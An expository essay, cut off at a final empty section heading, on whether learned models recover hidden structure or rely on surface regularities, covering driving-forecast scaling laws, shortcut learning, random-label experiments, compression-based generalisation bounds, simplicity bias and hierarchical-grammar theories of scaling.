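# How much structure learned models extract from statistical regularities in data

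## What it means to learn structure from statistical regularities

Many machine-learning models learn only by prediction. A driving model of this kind takes a few seconds of recorded traffic and forecasts the next few, and training adjusts the numbers inside it until the forecasts come closer to what the road users did. Nobody writes the rules of the road into it. Models that learn this way from driving, games or text often handle cases their makers did not expect, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the model has recovered part of the process that produced the data. Others think it has learned many shallow correlations, and that the data are regular enough for these to predict well.

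In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained such a model at Waymo, the robotaxi company, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The model takes in five seconds of data on the positions and speeds of surrounding road users, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then jointly forecasts the movements of eight road users over the next eleven seconds. At each step, it picks a small movement for each of them from a fixed list, much as a language model picks the next word.

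A model could lower the error of these forecasts by learning surface regularities or hidden structure. A surface regularity is a statistical pattern in the data that a model can use without representing what produced it. For example, a car ahead usually keeps its speed. Hidden structure consists of the rules, causes and variables that produce the data without appearing in them. For example, drivers yield because they want to avoid collisions, and that desire generates much of the data in the log, even though the log records only positions and speeds.

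On an open road with a steady gap between the cars, a keep-speed rule and a model that represents collision avoidance both forecast that the car ahead will carry on. If a lorry pulls out of a side street in front of that car, the keep-speed rule forecasts that the car will drive straight through the lorry, while the model that represents avoidance forecasts braking. But a model could also get this case right with one more local rule, that cars brake when something large enters their lane, which it could learn from a few thousand similar recordings. A more unusual case can separate that rule from a grasp of avoidance, such as a van rolling backwards down a hill towards the car behind it. Braking does not help there, and a driver who wants to avoid the crash will reverse.

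Recordings contain few such cases. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, classed 73.9% of nuScenes, a widely used public driving dataset, as driving straight ahead, where holding the present speed and direction is enough most of the time. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, describe models that "drive by inertia", extending the car's own motion instead of reading the scene. They argue that the excess of straight driving makes this worse, but that the root cause is the design of the models, which mix the car's own speed into their representation of the scene so early that the planner can rely on the speed and ignore the rest.

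### The basic terms

Loss is the model's average prediction error. For models that output probabilities, the usual measure is cross-entropy, in which an outcome the model gave probability p contributes an error of −log₂ p bits, averaged over all forecasts. Suppose that the car ahead brakes for a lorry in one forecast out of a thousand. A model with only the keep-speed rule gives braking a probability of 1/1000, for an error of about ten bits, while a model that represents yielding gives it 1/2, for an error of one bit. Averaged over the thousand forecasts, the difference is about 0.009 bits per forecast. The case that matters most to a passenger therefore hardly affects the loss, although a training procedure with enough data can still detect it.

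A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, for how loss falls as model size, data or computation grows. In its simplest form the loss is L = aC^(−b), where C is the amount of computation and a and b are constants. With b = 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Such a formula had held for language models over seven orders of magnitude before Baniodeh and colleagues fitted one to driving. They point out that, without a firm theory behind these formulas, nobody could assume one would hold there too. The formula predicts how much the loss will fall but not what the model will learn, since the loss would fall whether the model picked up ever rarer surface regularities or got a better grasp of hidden structure.

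The training distribution is the probability distribution that researchers assume the training examples come from. For the Waymo model, that is roughly the traffic around human-driven test cars in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In-distribution generalisation is good performance on new examples from the same distribution, which researchers usually measure on examples held back at random from the same collection. Out-of-distribution generalisation is good performance on examples from a different distribution, such as another city or another kind of vehicle. Memorisation is storing individual training examples, which gives perfect answers on those examples but does not by itself help with any others.

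A shortcut is a surface regularity that predicts well on the training distribution and fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched category, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules would have worked on the original layout: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test from the training distribution can distinguish these rules. The shortcut also depended on the network's design. This network was fully connected, and a convolutional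 network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) formalizes the condition. The observation x depends on relevant factors u and irrelevant factors v, which in the toy example are the shape and the position. The right answer y depends only on u, so p(y|x) = p(y|u). A learned policy π takes a shortcut when π(y|x) ≠ π(y|u), meaning that v affects its output. It can learn a shortcut when u and v are not independent in the training data, that is, when p_train(u,v) ≠ p_train(u)p_train(v).

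Shortcuts can be much harder to spot when a model's actions affect its later inputs. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network that learns to drive from pictures that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings almost perfectly, but a network following it on the road would never start to brake for a pedestrian. They produced the same effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. The network given this extra symbol had a lower loss on held-out examples but played worse, so the held-out loss did not reveal the problem. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) instead attributes the problem to the shift in inputs caused by the model's own actions, and argues that researchers should measure and correct that shift directly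 rather than search for the right causes.

"World model" is the term with the least settled meaning. Here it means an internal representation of the state and rules of the process behind the data, which the model uses to predict. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, complains that the literature uses the term both for explicit simulators, which a planner can run forward, and for the predictive regularities implicit in a large network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a test for the implicit kind. A simple function, such as a linear one, must be able to read a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity, and the network's output must follow from that activity. They count the world model as learned only if an equally simple function cannot read the same state directly from the input,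 since otherwise the state was already easy to read in the data.

Li and colleagues' criteria for a world model concern how a system represents the present state, not the effects of actions. They also do not infer a world model from accurate predictions. A program could predict every board position in noughts and crosses from a table of all move sequences, and they see little sense in saying that the table has a model of the game.

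A model can predict the recorded future accurately and still be wrong about what would have happened under other actions. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports that, in a simulated block-pushing task, an intervention lowered a model's total long-range prediction error but raised its normalised error about how the results of different actions differ. A planner needs those differences to choose between actions.

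### The puzzle and three answers to it

By 2017, image classifiers scored very well on test pictures, sometimes better than people, but changes that a person would barely notice could make the same networks give a wrong label with high confidence. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) took this fragility as a sign that the networks had not learned high-level concepts, and asked how such a network could "manage to generalize so well".

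The question combines a premise (the network has no high-level concepts) with an observation (it generalises well). People give three different answers, depending on which of these they accept.

The recovery answer is that training pushes the network towards the process that generated the data, because prediction is easiest for a model that has that process right, and good performance on new cases follows. If this is correct, performance should hold when the surface changes but the rules stay the same, so the network should handle a fallen tree as well as a lorry. Researchers should also find the relevant state inside the network, and when they change it, the forecast should change to match. It would also mean that the recordings contain enough information to identify the process, at least over the range the tests cover. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes the empirical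 findings as mixed, and links recovery to a bias towards low-complexity functions, the choice of training task and the architecture.

Under the local-rules answer, the premise holds. The network has a huge collection of partial regularities, each valid in some region, that together cover most of what comes up. This predicts that the network will do well when a situation breaks down into familiar pieces, fail suddenly when it does not, and depend on details that should not matter. Forecasting models show some of this dependence. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that deleting road users who had no influence on the driver still changed the forecasts. A smooth scaling law is consistent with this answer, because more data and larger models would add more rules. The answer implies that the world, as recorded, has many small regularities that overlap well.

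Jo and Bengio's explanation is similar but adds a separate claim. They argued that training and test pictures share superficial cues, so a network can score highly on both without learning any concepts. To support this, they filtered the pictures in ways that left them recognisable to people, and found gaps of up to 28% in test accuracy.

Taken alone, that addition is the resemblance answer, which is that the test is closer to the training data than it seems. If that is right, the words "so well" overstate the model's success. Accuracy should also fall as test cases get further from their nearest training examples, and removing the similar examples from the training set should remove much of the success. Researchers have tested this on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions from hundreds of millions of pairs collected from the web. CLIP does well on sketches and paintings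 of objects, which earlier models trained on photographs handled badly.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP classifies sketches well mainly because its training data contains similar pictures. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches without a close counterpart in its training data and up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate there. But its accuracy fell only slightly when they removed every training picture that was closer to the test pictures than anything in ImageNet, an older collection of mostly photographs, and trained it again.

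A year later, much the same group found a gap in that test. The removal had taken out near-copies of the test pictures, but at least 6.4% of the collection of 187 million, some twelve million pictures, were still drawings, paintings or other renditions. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore sorted the data by style and trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, after which it did markedly worse on renditions. They conclude that training on web-scale data gives an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. The evidence is strong for sketches and paintings, but it does not show that the training set must contain every style or distortion. *LAION-C* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it must, because the best models matched or beat the best human observers on six distortions designed to be new even to web-scale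 collections.

The answers can be true together. A test's resemblance to the training data leaves open whether the model handles familiar material through rules of thumb or through a representation of the process. A single model can also combine the two. Li and colleagues allow for approximate and mixed behaviour in their definition, since networks rarely compute any task perfectly. For example, a driving model might represent lanes and right of way quite faithfully but forecast pedestrians' movements by extending their last few steps.

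### Two kinds of surprise

Low test error on fresh examples from the training distribution has surprised researchers for different reasons. Jo and Bengio were puzzled because they thought good test scores ought to require concepts. Many statisticians had low expectations because large networks have room to memorise their whole training set. A model may score well because it has learned hidden structure, but it may also have learned surface regularities of the training distribution, which hold in fresh examples too. Only patterns that arose by chance in the particular training set fail to carry over, and a model that relies on those does badly on the test.

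In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found that assuming people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction could beat the best neural networks of the time. Researchers had overestimated either how much those networks learned from their extra inputs or how much useful information those inputs contained. When such a simple rule predicts this well, a model's low error on the task mostly reflects how regular walking is.

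Transfer to new conditions is surprising for a different reason. The old regularities may no longer hold, so a model that still performs well must be relying on something that did not change. The driving results are an example. Baniodeh and colleagues found that driving in simulation improved as the loss fell, contrary to the conventional wisdom that accuracy on recordings is a poor guide to how a model drives once its own choices affect what happens next. The strength of such evidence depends on how new the conditions are to the model, which is hard to judge from outside. Sketches were new to a network trained only on photographs, but CLIP's training data included sketches, and its users were still surprised by its success with them.

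A held-out test from the same source can measure how well a model predicts, but it cannot distinguish between recovery, local rules and resemblance. Experiments in games and artificial worlds can compare a network's internal state with known rules, and altered inputs can show which cues its answers depend on. Driving models can also be tested on the road or in a simulator, where a mistake changes what the model sees next and a wrong rule has consequences that a recording would not show.

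## Theory: why models that could memorise still generalise

Large networks have enough parameters (adjustable numbers) to memorise their training sets, yet they often do well on new data. The leading explanation is based on description length. If a model takes few bits to write down and still fits many examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck. The argument is mathematically sound, but it needs an assumption about the data and covers only test cases from the training distribution.

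### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether image classifiers have the capacity to memorise their training pictures. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, with a random one. A picture of a cat might be labelled "ship", and nothing in the picture could help a network predict its label. They then trained standard networks on these pictures without changing any settings, and did the same with ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes.

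They expected training to stall or slow down badly. Instead the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The results for Inception, a convolutional design, without any of the usual techniques against overfitting, were:

| Training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
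| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The usual explanation for good test scores was limited capacity, meaning that a family of models can fit only some of the possible labellings. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Another is Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the best model in the family can match random labels on average. Training networks on random labels comes close to measuring this directly. If capacity is small compared with the number of examples, classical theorems guarantee that training error is close to true error. These networks could fit random labels, so their capacity is too large for the theorems to give a useful guarantee.

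The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same pictures, network and training procedure, but the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. Any explanation of this difference has to include how the labels relate to the pictures, because nothing else differed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of regularisation, techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Switching all of it off lowered Inception's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.84% to 59.80% on ImageNet. Regularisation clearly helps, but random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so most of the network's accuracy remains without it.

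When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Each network had both learned the real pattern and memorised the exceptions. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) show why classical guarantees cannot cover this case. If a fraction q of labels is pure noise, even the best possible model has an error of q on new data. A network with no training error therefore has a gap of at least q between its training and test error, however much data it gets.

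Memorising does not stop a network from picking up regularities in its inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on entirely random labels still learned properties of the images. What they learned sometimes helped and sometimes hurt later training on other images.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the compression bound

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these enormous models are simple. One candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, which dates from the 1960s. It is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given object. A million zeros have a very short program, but a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of flips, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most one string in 512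 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

No algorithm can compute this quantity in general, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. For a trained network, one such limit is the size of its compressed file plus the size of the code that runs it.

The compression bound connects this length to generalisation. Take a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let R̂(h) be the training error of a model h on n independent examples, and R(h) its true error, the average over the whole training distribution. Suppose first that someone picks h before seeing any data. The training error is then like an opinion poll with n respondents, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that it is too optimistic by t or more:

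P(R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Training picks the model after seeing the data, and among enough models some will fit by luck. The guarantee must therefore hold for all of them at once. To get this, fix a code in advance that gives every model a binary description, and in which no description is the beginning of another. If k is the length of a model's description, the sum of 2^(−k) over all models in such a code is at most 1. Now choose a small total probability of failure, δ, and allow each model a share 2^(−k)δ of it. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives

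t = √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's true error is at most its training error plus its own t, including the model that training produces.

With k at one million bits (125 kilobytes) and δ at 5%, t is about 0.19 for ten million examples and 0.019 for a billion. Lowering δ for more confidence barely increases t, since at 5% ln(1/δ) adds only 3 to a term of 693,000.

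The formula does not include the number of parameters, but this helps a network only if it compresses well. At 32 bits each, the 1.65 million parameters of the CIFAR-10 network take up 53 million bits. With 50,000 examples, the formula then gives t = 19, which is useless for an error that cannot exceed 1. A code that gives some models short descriptions must give others longer ones, so it helps only if the models with short descriptions also fit the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same point about a learner's prior preferences.

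Random labels rule out a short description. With ten classes, each random label carries about 3.3 bits, so a network that reproduces n of them almost certainly needs about 3.3n bits. The formula then gives a t of 1.07 for any n. The compression bound can therefore distinguish the two kinds of training run, which capacity cannot. It can also give usable numbers. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites a related 2022 bound by Lotfi and others that limits the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

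### No free lunch

The bound shows that a short model that fits the data will generalise, but not that such a model exists. For most conceivable datasets none does, which is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems. In the version David Wolpert published in 1996, every learning method averages 50% on unseen examples across all possible two-class problems. Three unseen pictures, for example, can be labelled in eight ways, and if all labellings are equally likely, the training labels carry no information about which is right. In another version, every learning method fails on some task where a different method succeeds. Many people concluded that each kind of problem needs a specially designed method.

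Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the theorems but reject averaging over all possible problems. Nearly all of those problems have incompressible labels, but the researchers argue that real problems do not. To check, they used trained networks to compress the labels. Storing each label takes about as many bits as the network's cross-entropy error on it, and the network itself must also be stored. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the total was well below the number of bits needed to write the labels out directly, which would almost never happen with random labels.

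They also argue that networks favour simple functions even outside the domain they were designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image in which each pixel represented one column, and trained a convolutional network on the images. Convolutional networks are designed for data in which neighbouring pixels are related, which was not the case here. The network still did well, and the compression bound was close to its actual test error.

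One test of language models used number sequences generated by small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, gave a sequence exponentially lower probability the longer its shortest formula was, and this bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. GPT-2, an earlier model, favoured simple sequences even before training, when its weights were random.

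The tables are the best evidence here because they relate a network's description length to its measured error on real data. GPT-3's preference for simple sequences could come from its training text, which presumably contains far more of them than complicated ones. Training text can't explain the untrained GPT-2's preference, but "simple" in that test meant repeating a short pattern, and a tendency to repeat is very different from a preference for the regularities in photographs or traffic.

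### Wilson's case that deep learning is not so mysterious

Wilson argues that neural networks are not the only models that generalise despite being able to memorise. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers up to 150, fitted with a penalty that doubles with each higher power. It uses the high powers only when the low ones can't fit the data. It therefore fits a sensible curve to structured data, but can also pass through every point of pure noise. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduces the results of the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. It has no training error, and its test accuracy falls gradually as more labels are randomised.

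In each case, a very flexible family of models comes with a preference for its simple members. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias and also uses it to explain double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. He argues that once a model is big enough to fit the training data perfectly, adding parameters mostly adds parameter settings that fit the data with a simple function, so training is more likely to find one of them. Simple linear models also show double descent, and physicists had described it by 1989.

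This argument convincingly answers the claim that the capacity to memorise should prevent generalisation, but it leaves more questions open than the title suggests. Wilson grants that nobody fully understands why larger networks end up more compressible, and he lists representation learning among the things that do set networks apart. Unlike a polynomial, whose powers are fixed in advance, a network has to find useful features in raw pixels or text, and the bound does not explain how.

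### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, were the first to prove a generalization bound for language models that is better than random guessing. Because the words of a text depend on one another, the researchers treated whole documents as the independent examples. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so they mixed a small amount of uniform guessing into every prediction, which caps the loss. They also trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, so that a short list of numbers determined all the changes to its initial random weights.

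The bound for this compressed model guarantees a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 15.62 for random guessing. A second bound guarantees that the model gets the next token wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing. Its measured loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits. An ordinarily trained GPT-2 reached 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits, far worse than guessing. Of these two models, only the compressed one had a useful guarantee, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

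They found that shuffling the tokens within each sequence made the next-token guarantee vacuous, so the compressed model had learned something about word order. They also report better bounds for larger models, though the improvement is small and they had tuned the larger models less. At 849 million parameters, the bound on loss was 12.01 bits, and the bound on next-token error was 96.51%, no better than before.

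Later work extended meaningful bounds to much more useful models. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) used mathematics for dependent sequences to count single tokens, rather than documents, as data points. Having many more data points let them compress less severely and obtain meaningful bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes fluent text. Wilson also cites *Larger Language Models Provably Generalize Better* by Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) for bounds on models with billions of parameters that match the well-known Chinchilla scaling laws for language models.

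These results rule out pure memorisation for the models they cover. They cannot distinguish recovery from local rules, because the bound depends only on the length of the description. A million-bit description could be a compact account of how the data arise or twenty thousand separate rules of fifty bits each, and the bound would be the same.

### What the argument assumes about the data

The main recent objection, from Sterkenburg and colleagues, concerns the word "simple". The classical theorems are about the capacity of a whole family of models, while the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, which depends on the language used to describe it. The curves sin(αx), for example, have only one parameter, but by choosing α one can fit arbitrarily many points with any labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity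 of an individual model to good generalisation as the classical theorems link the capacity of a family. They argue that the compression bound does not provide this link, because it is tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the problem.

Zhang and colleagues had already found a case where a natural measure of simplicity failed. For linear models, the usual training method picks the solution with the smallest weights overall. On a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step increased the overall size of that solution's weights from about 220 to 390. By this measure the model should have got worse, but its test error halved from 1.2% to 0.6%.

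Wilson argues that the choice of language matters little, because a compiler can translate any programming language into any other. Description lengths in two languages therefore differ by at most the length of the compiler, which he puts at kilobytes, negligible next to terabytes of data. This argument works for large language models but less well for small datasets. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 examples, a one-kilobyte description already gives a t of about 0.24, so a difference of a few kilobytes decides whether the guarantee is useful.

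The bound remains valid in any language fixed in advance. But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that it shifts the question from the network to why a short model fits the data. One possible answer is that the world is simple, but they think this claim is too strong to explain much. They also suggest that people make data simple by the way they choose categories, collect examples and put them into a standard form. On that view, part of a network's success on CIFAR-10 comes from the work of the people who assembled the dataset. They think this explanation applies less to text from the internet, which model builders use largely as they find it.

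### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

Even with a tight bound, R(h) is an average over the training distribution. The position rule for telling stars from moons was excellent by this standard. A rule based on shape would have had the same training error and very probably a longer description, so the bound would have been lower for the position rule.

The bound extends to new conditions if we add D, the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probabilities under the old and new distributions. Since the loss is at most 1, the error can rise by no more than D. If new pictures of stars and moons place both shapes in all four corners equally often, half of them show a combination absent from training, so D is 0.5. The extended bound then allows an error of 50%, which is exactly the position rule's error on the new pictures. This bound is correct, but nobody can work out D from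 the training data alone.

Shah and colleagues tested which features neural networks use when a simple feature and more complex ones each predict the label perfectly. One dataset in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) paired handwritten digits with photographs. After training, they scrambled either the simple feature or the complex ones and measured how well the network still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the complex features left the score at 1.00, while scrambling only the simple feature lowered it to about 0.5. The networks had relied on only the simplest feature, and this held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent designs.

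These datasets are artificial, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a "feature" in an ordinary photograph. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a rigorous definition and establishes the effect for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than those in use. The harm can also occur without a planted shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on one group of examples than another merely because that group is more complex for the network, even when the training set contains equal numbers of both.

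The preference for simple rules that helps explain good test scores can therefore also produce shortcuts. Which of the two happens depends on how often the data contradict the simple rule. In the earlier example, the car brakes for a lorry in one forecast out of a thousand, and representing yielding saved about 0.009 bits per forecast over the keep-speed rule. If yielding takes a million bits to describe, adding it shortens the total description of model and data only when there are more than about 110 million forecasts. With fewer forecasts, the total description is shorter if the model treats cars as never yielding. Epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure, builds on this trade-off.

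A large dataset can thus justify the extra bits needed to encode hidden structure, but the bound does not guarantee that training will find that structure. With a million-bit model and a billion independent forecasts, true error may exceed training error by as much as 0.019, while getting every lorry wrong adds only 0.001 to a model's error rate. Reducing t to 0.001 would take about 350 billion independent forecasts, and forecasts made a second apart on the same road are far from independent.

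## Theory: how surface correlations reveal hidden structure

A group of physicists has proposed how training could find hidden structure in data. Hidden variables cause correlations in the observed data, and a deep network can use these correlations to reconstruct the variables, starting with those closest to the observed data. The physicists tested the idea first on artificial data with known rules and later on text.

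### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial classification tasks. It imitates the way a picture of an animal contains a face and a body, the face contains eyes and a mouth, and these consist of edges. A program generates each example from the top down:

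1. It picks one of n_c class labels.
2. It replaces the label with s high-level symbols. Each label has m possible expansions of this kind, and the program picks one at random.
3. It replaces each of those symbols with s lower-level symbols, again picking one of the symbol's m expansions.
4. It stops after L rounds of replacement, which leave a string of s^L visible symbols.

The network gets only the visible string and the label. The program draws the list of expansions at random once and uses it for every example. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knew the rules could work back from the string to the label. The m expansions of one symbol are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label.

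With eight classes, three levels and eight possible expansions per symbol, each into a pair (s = 2), the visible string has eight symbols. Producing it takes seven expansions: one for the label, two at the next level and four at the last. There are therefore 8 × 8⁷, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. If each level has a vocabulary of eight symbols, these are all the possible strings of that length. Changing a single visible symbol can change the label, so a new string's resemblance to a training example is a poor guide to its class.

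### Why synonyms have the same correlations

Suppose a hidden symbol A expands into "gh" or "hi", and a hidden symbol B into "gg" or "ih". Because the rules are random, A will by chance be more common in some classes than in others. Say 30% of the inputs that start with A belong to class 1, but only 10% of those that start with B. The choice between "gh" and "hi" is a separate random draw that affects nothing else in the input. Class 1 therefore makes up 30% of the inputs that start with "gh" and 30% of those that start with "hi", but only 10% of those that start with "gg" and 10% of those that start with "ih". A learner that counts how often each pair occurs with each class can sort the four pairs into the right two groups, even though A and B never appear in the data.

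Replacing each pair with the name of its group halves the length of the string, and the shorter string follows the same kind of rules with one fewer level. Repeating this L times gives the label. Learning surface regularities can therefore help a learner find hidden structure, since here it can infer the hidden symbols from the pair frequencies.

The counts must be accurate enough to tell real differences from chance. In the example, a label can fill a given position in 8³ = 512 ways, but there are only 64 different pairs, so each pair comes up in about eight of those ways. Some come up in more and some in fewer, and the typical variation is about 1/√8, or 35%. This variation is the signal. The noise comes from counting in a limited training set. Of P training examples, about P/512 belong to a given class and have a given pair in that position, and a count of that size typically varies by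 1/√(P/512). Signal and noise are equal when P/512 is 8, which means 4,096 examples, or one in 4,096 of the possible inputs. In general, the number is

P* ≈ n_c m^L

The argument is approximate and assumes a large m, but it predicted the experimental results well. Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one more layer than the hierarchy has levels, and counted a task as learned when the error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The number of examples needed followed the formula for different values of m and L. Networks with only one hidden layer needed a large fraction of all possible inputs.

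The researchers also looked for the grouping inside the networks. They swapped every visible pair for a synonym and compared the resulting change in a layer's activity with the difference in activity between two unrelated inputs. From the second layer upwards, the change fell to nearly zero at about the same training-set size as the drop in test error, which shows that the networks had learned to treat synonyms as equivalent.

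One control experiment shows that the networks need these correlations to learn. The researchers chose the rules so that every pair was equally common under every class. The hierarchy had the same depth and its rules still determined every label, but the networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs. So a model's failure to learn is weak evidence that its data lack structure.

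It is much less clear whether photographs resemble these artificial strings. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, and estimate that 1,000 to 30,000 examples are needed, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose those values because they seemed reasonable, and the estimate spans a wide range, so the agreement is only a rough check.

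### From class labels to the next token

Language models learn without class labels, so in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), Cagnetta and Wyart trained networks to predict the last symbol of each string from the others. They generated the strings with a version of the same model that produces only some of the possible strings, because otherwise the last symbol would be unpredictable. This version is a simple probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expand each symbol with fixed probabilities regardless of its neighbours.

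Two visible symbols are correlated because they descend from a common hidden symbol, and the correlation is weaker the higher up that symbol is. More distant symbols mostly have higher common ancestors, so detecting their correlations takes more data. For a vocabulary of 32 symbols, eight synonyms, pairs and three levels, the formula in the paper gives these thresholds:

| Earlier symbols whose correlation with the last one is detectable | Training examples needed |
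|---|---|
| The one next to it | about 340 |
| The nearest three | about 22,000 |
| All seven | about 1.4 million |

As before, pairs with the same correlations to the last symbol are synonyms, so a network that can detect these correlations can use them to rebuild the hidden symbols. This is much more efficient than memorising whole strings, because the grammar produces 67 million of them.

The loss of the trained transformers (the network design behind most language models) fell in steps near these thresholds. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the input, the loss stopped falling at the step that matched the remaining length. In a grammar with many levels, the steps together approximate a power law. A smooth scaling law can thus result from a model learning successively higher levels of the grammar in separate steps.

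They then tested the idea on lines from Shakespeare's plays and on Wikipedia articles, treating each character as a token. Correlations in the Shakespeare text fell with distance t roughly as t^(−1.4). Since sampling noise scales as the inverse square root of the amount of data, doubling the distance over which correlations are detectable should take about seven times as much text. The transformers' losses levelled off where this relationship predicted. The test supports the link between the amount of data and usable context, but it does not show that the networks rebuilt a hidden grammar of English.

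### Predicting a scaling exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this relationship into a numerical prediction. They needed two properties of a text:

- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards a floor as n^(−γ).
- The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).

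With P training tokens, sampling noise in the correlations is about P^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n is detectable while n^(−β) is larger than that, so the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model learns quickly to use everything within that distance, its remaining excess loss is the uncertainty left at that context length. Putting the two together gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

They measured both properties on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

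| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

An exponent of 0.185 means that ten times as much text removes about 35% of the excess loss, while 0.141 means about 28%. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text and fitted exponents to the results. The 95% intervals overlapped the predictions when the researchers fitted all eight points for WikiText, and up to ten of the first twelve for TinyStories. The loss curves for different context lengths also fell onto nearly a single curve after rescaling by γ and β, which is a more demanding test than matching one slope.

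Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust any part of the formula to fit the scaling results, but they did not get γ from the text alone. Most long contexts occur too rarely to estimate the uncertainty by counting, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several quite different architectures gave similar values, which supports their view that γ is a property of the text. The tests also reached a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, while current models accept 100,000 or more.

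### Learning from latents instead of tokens

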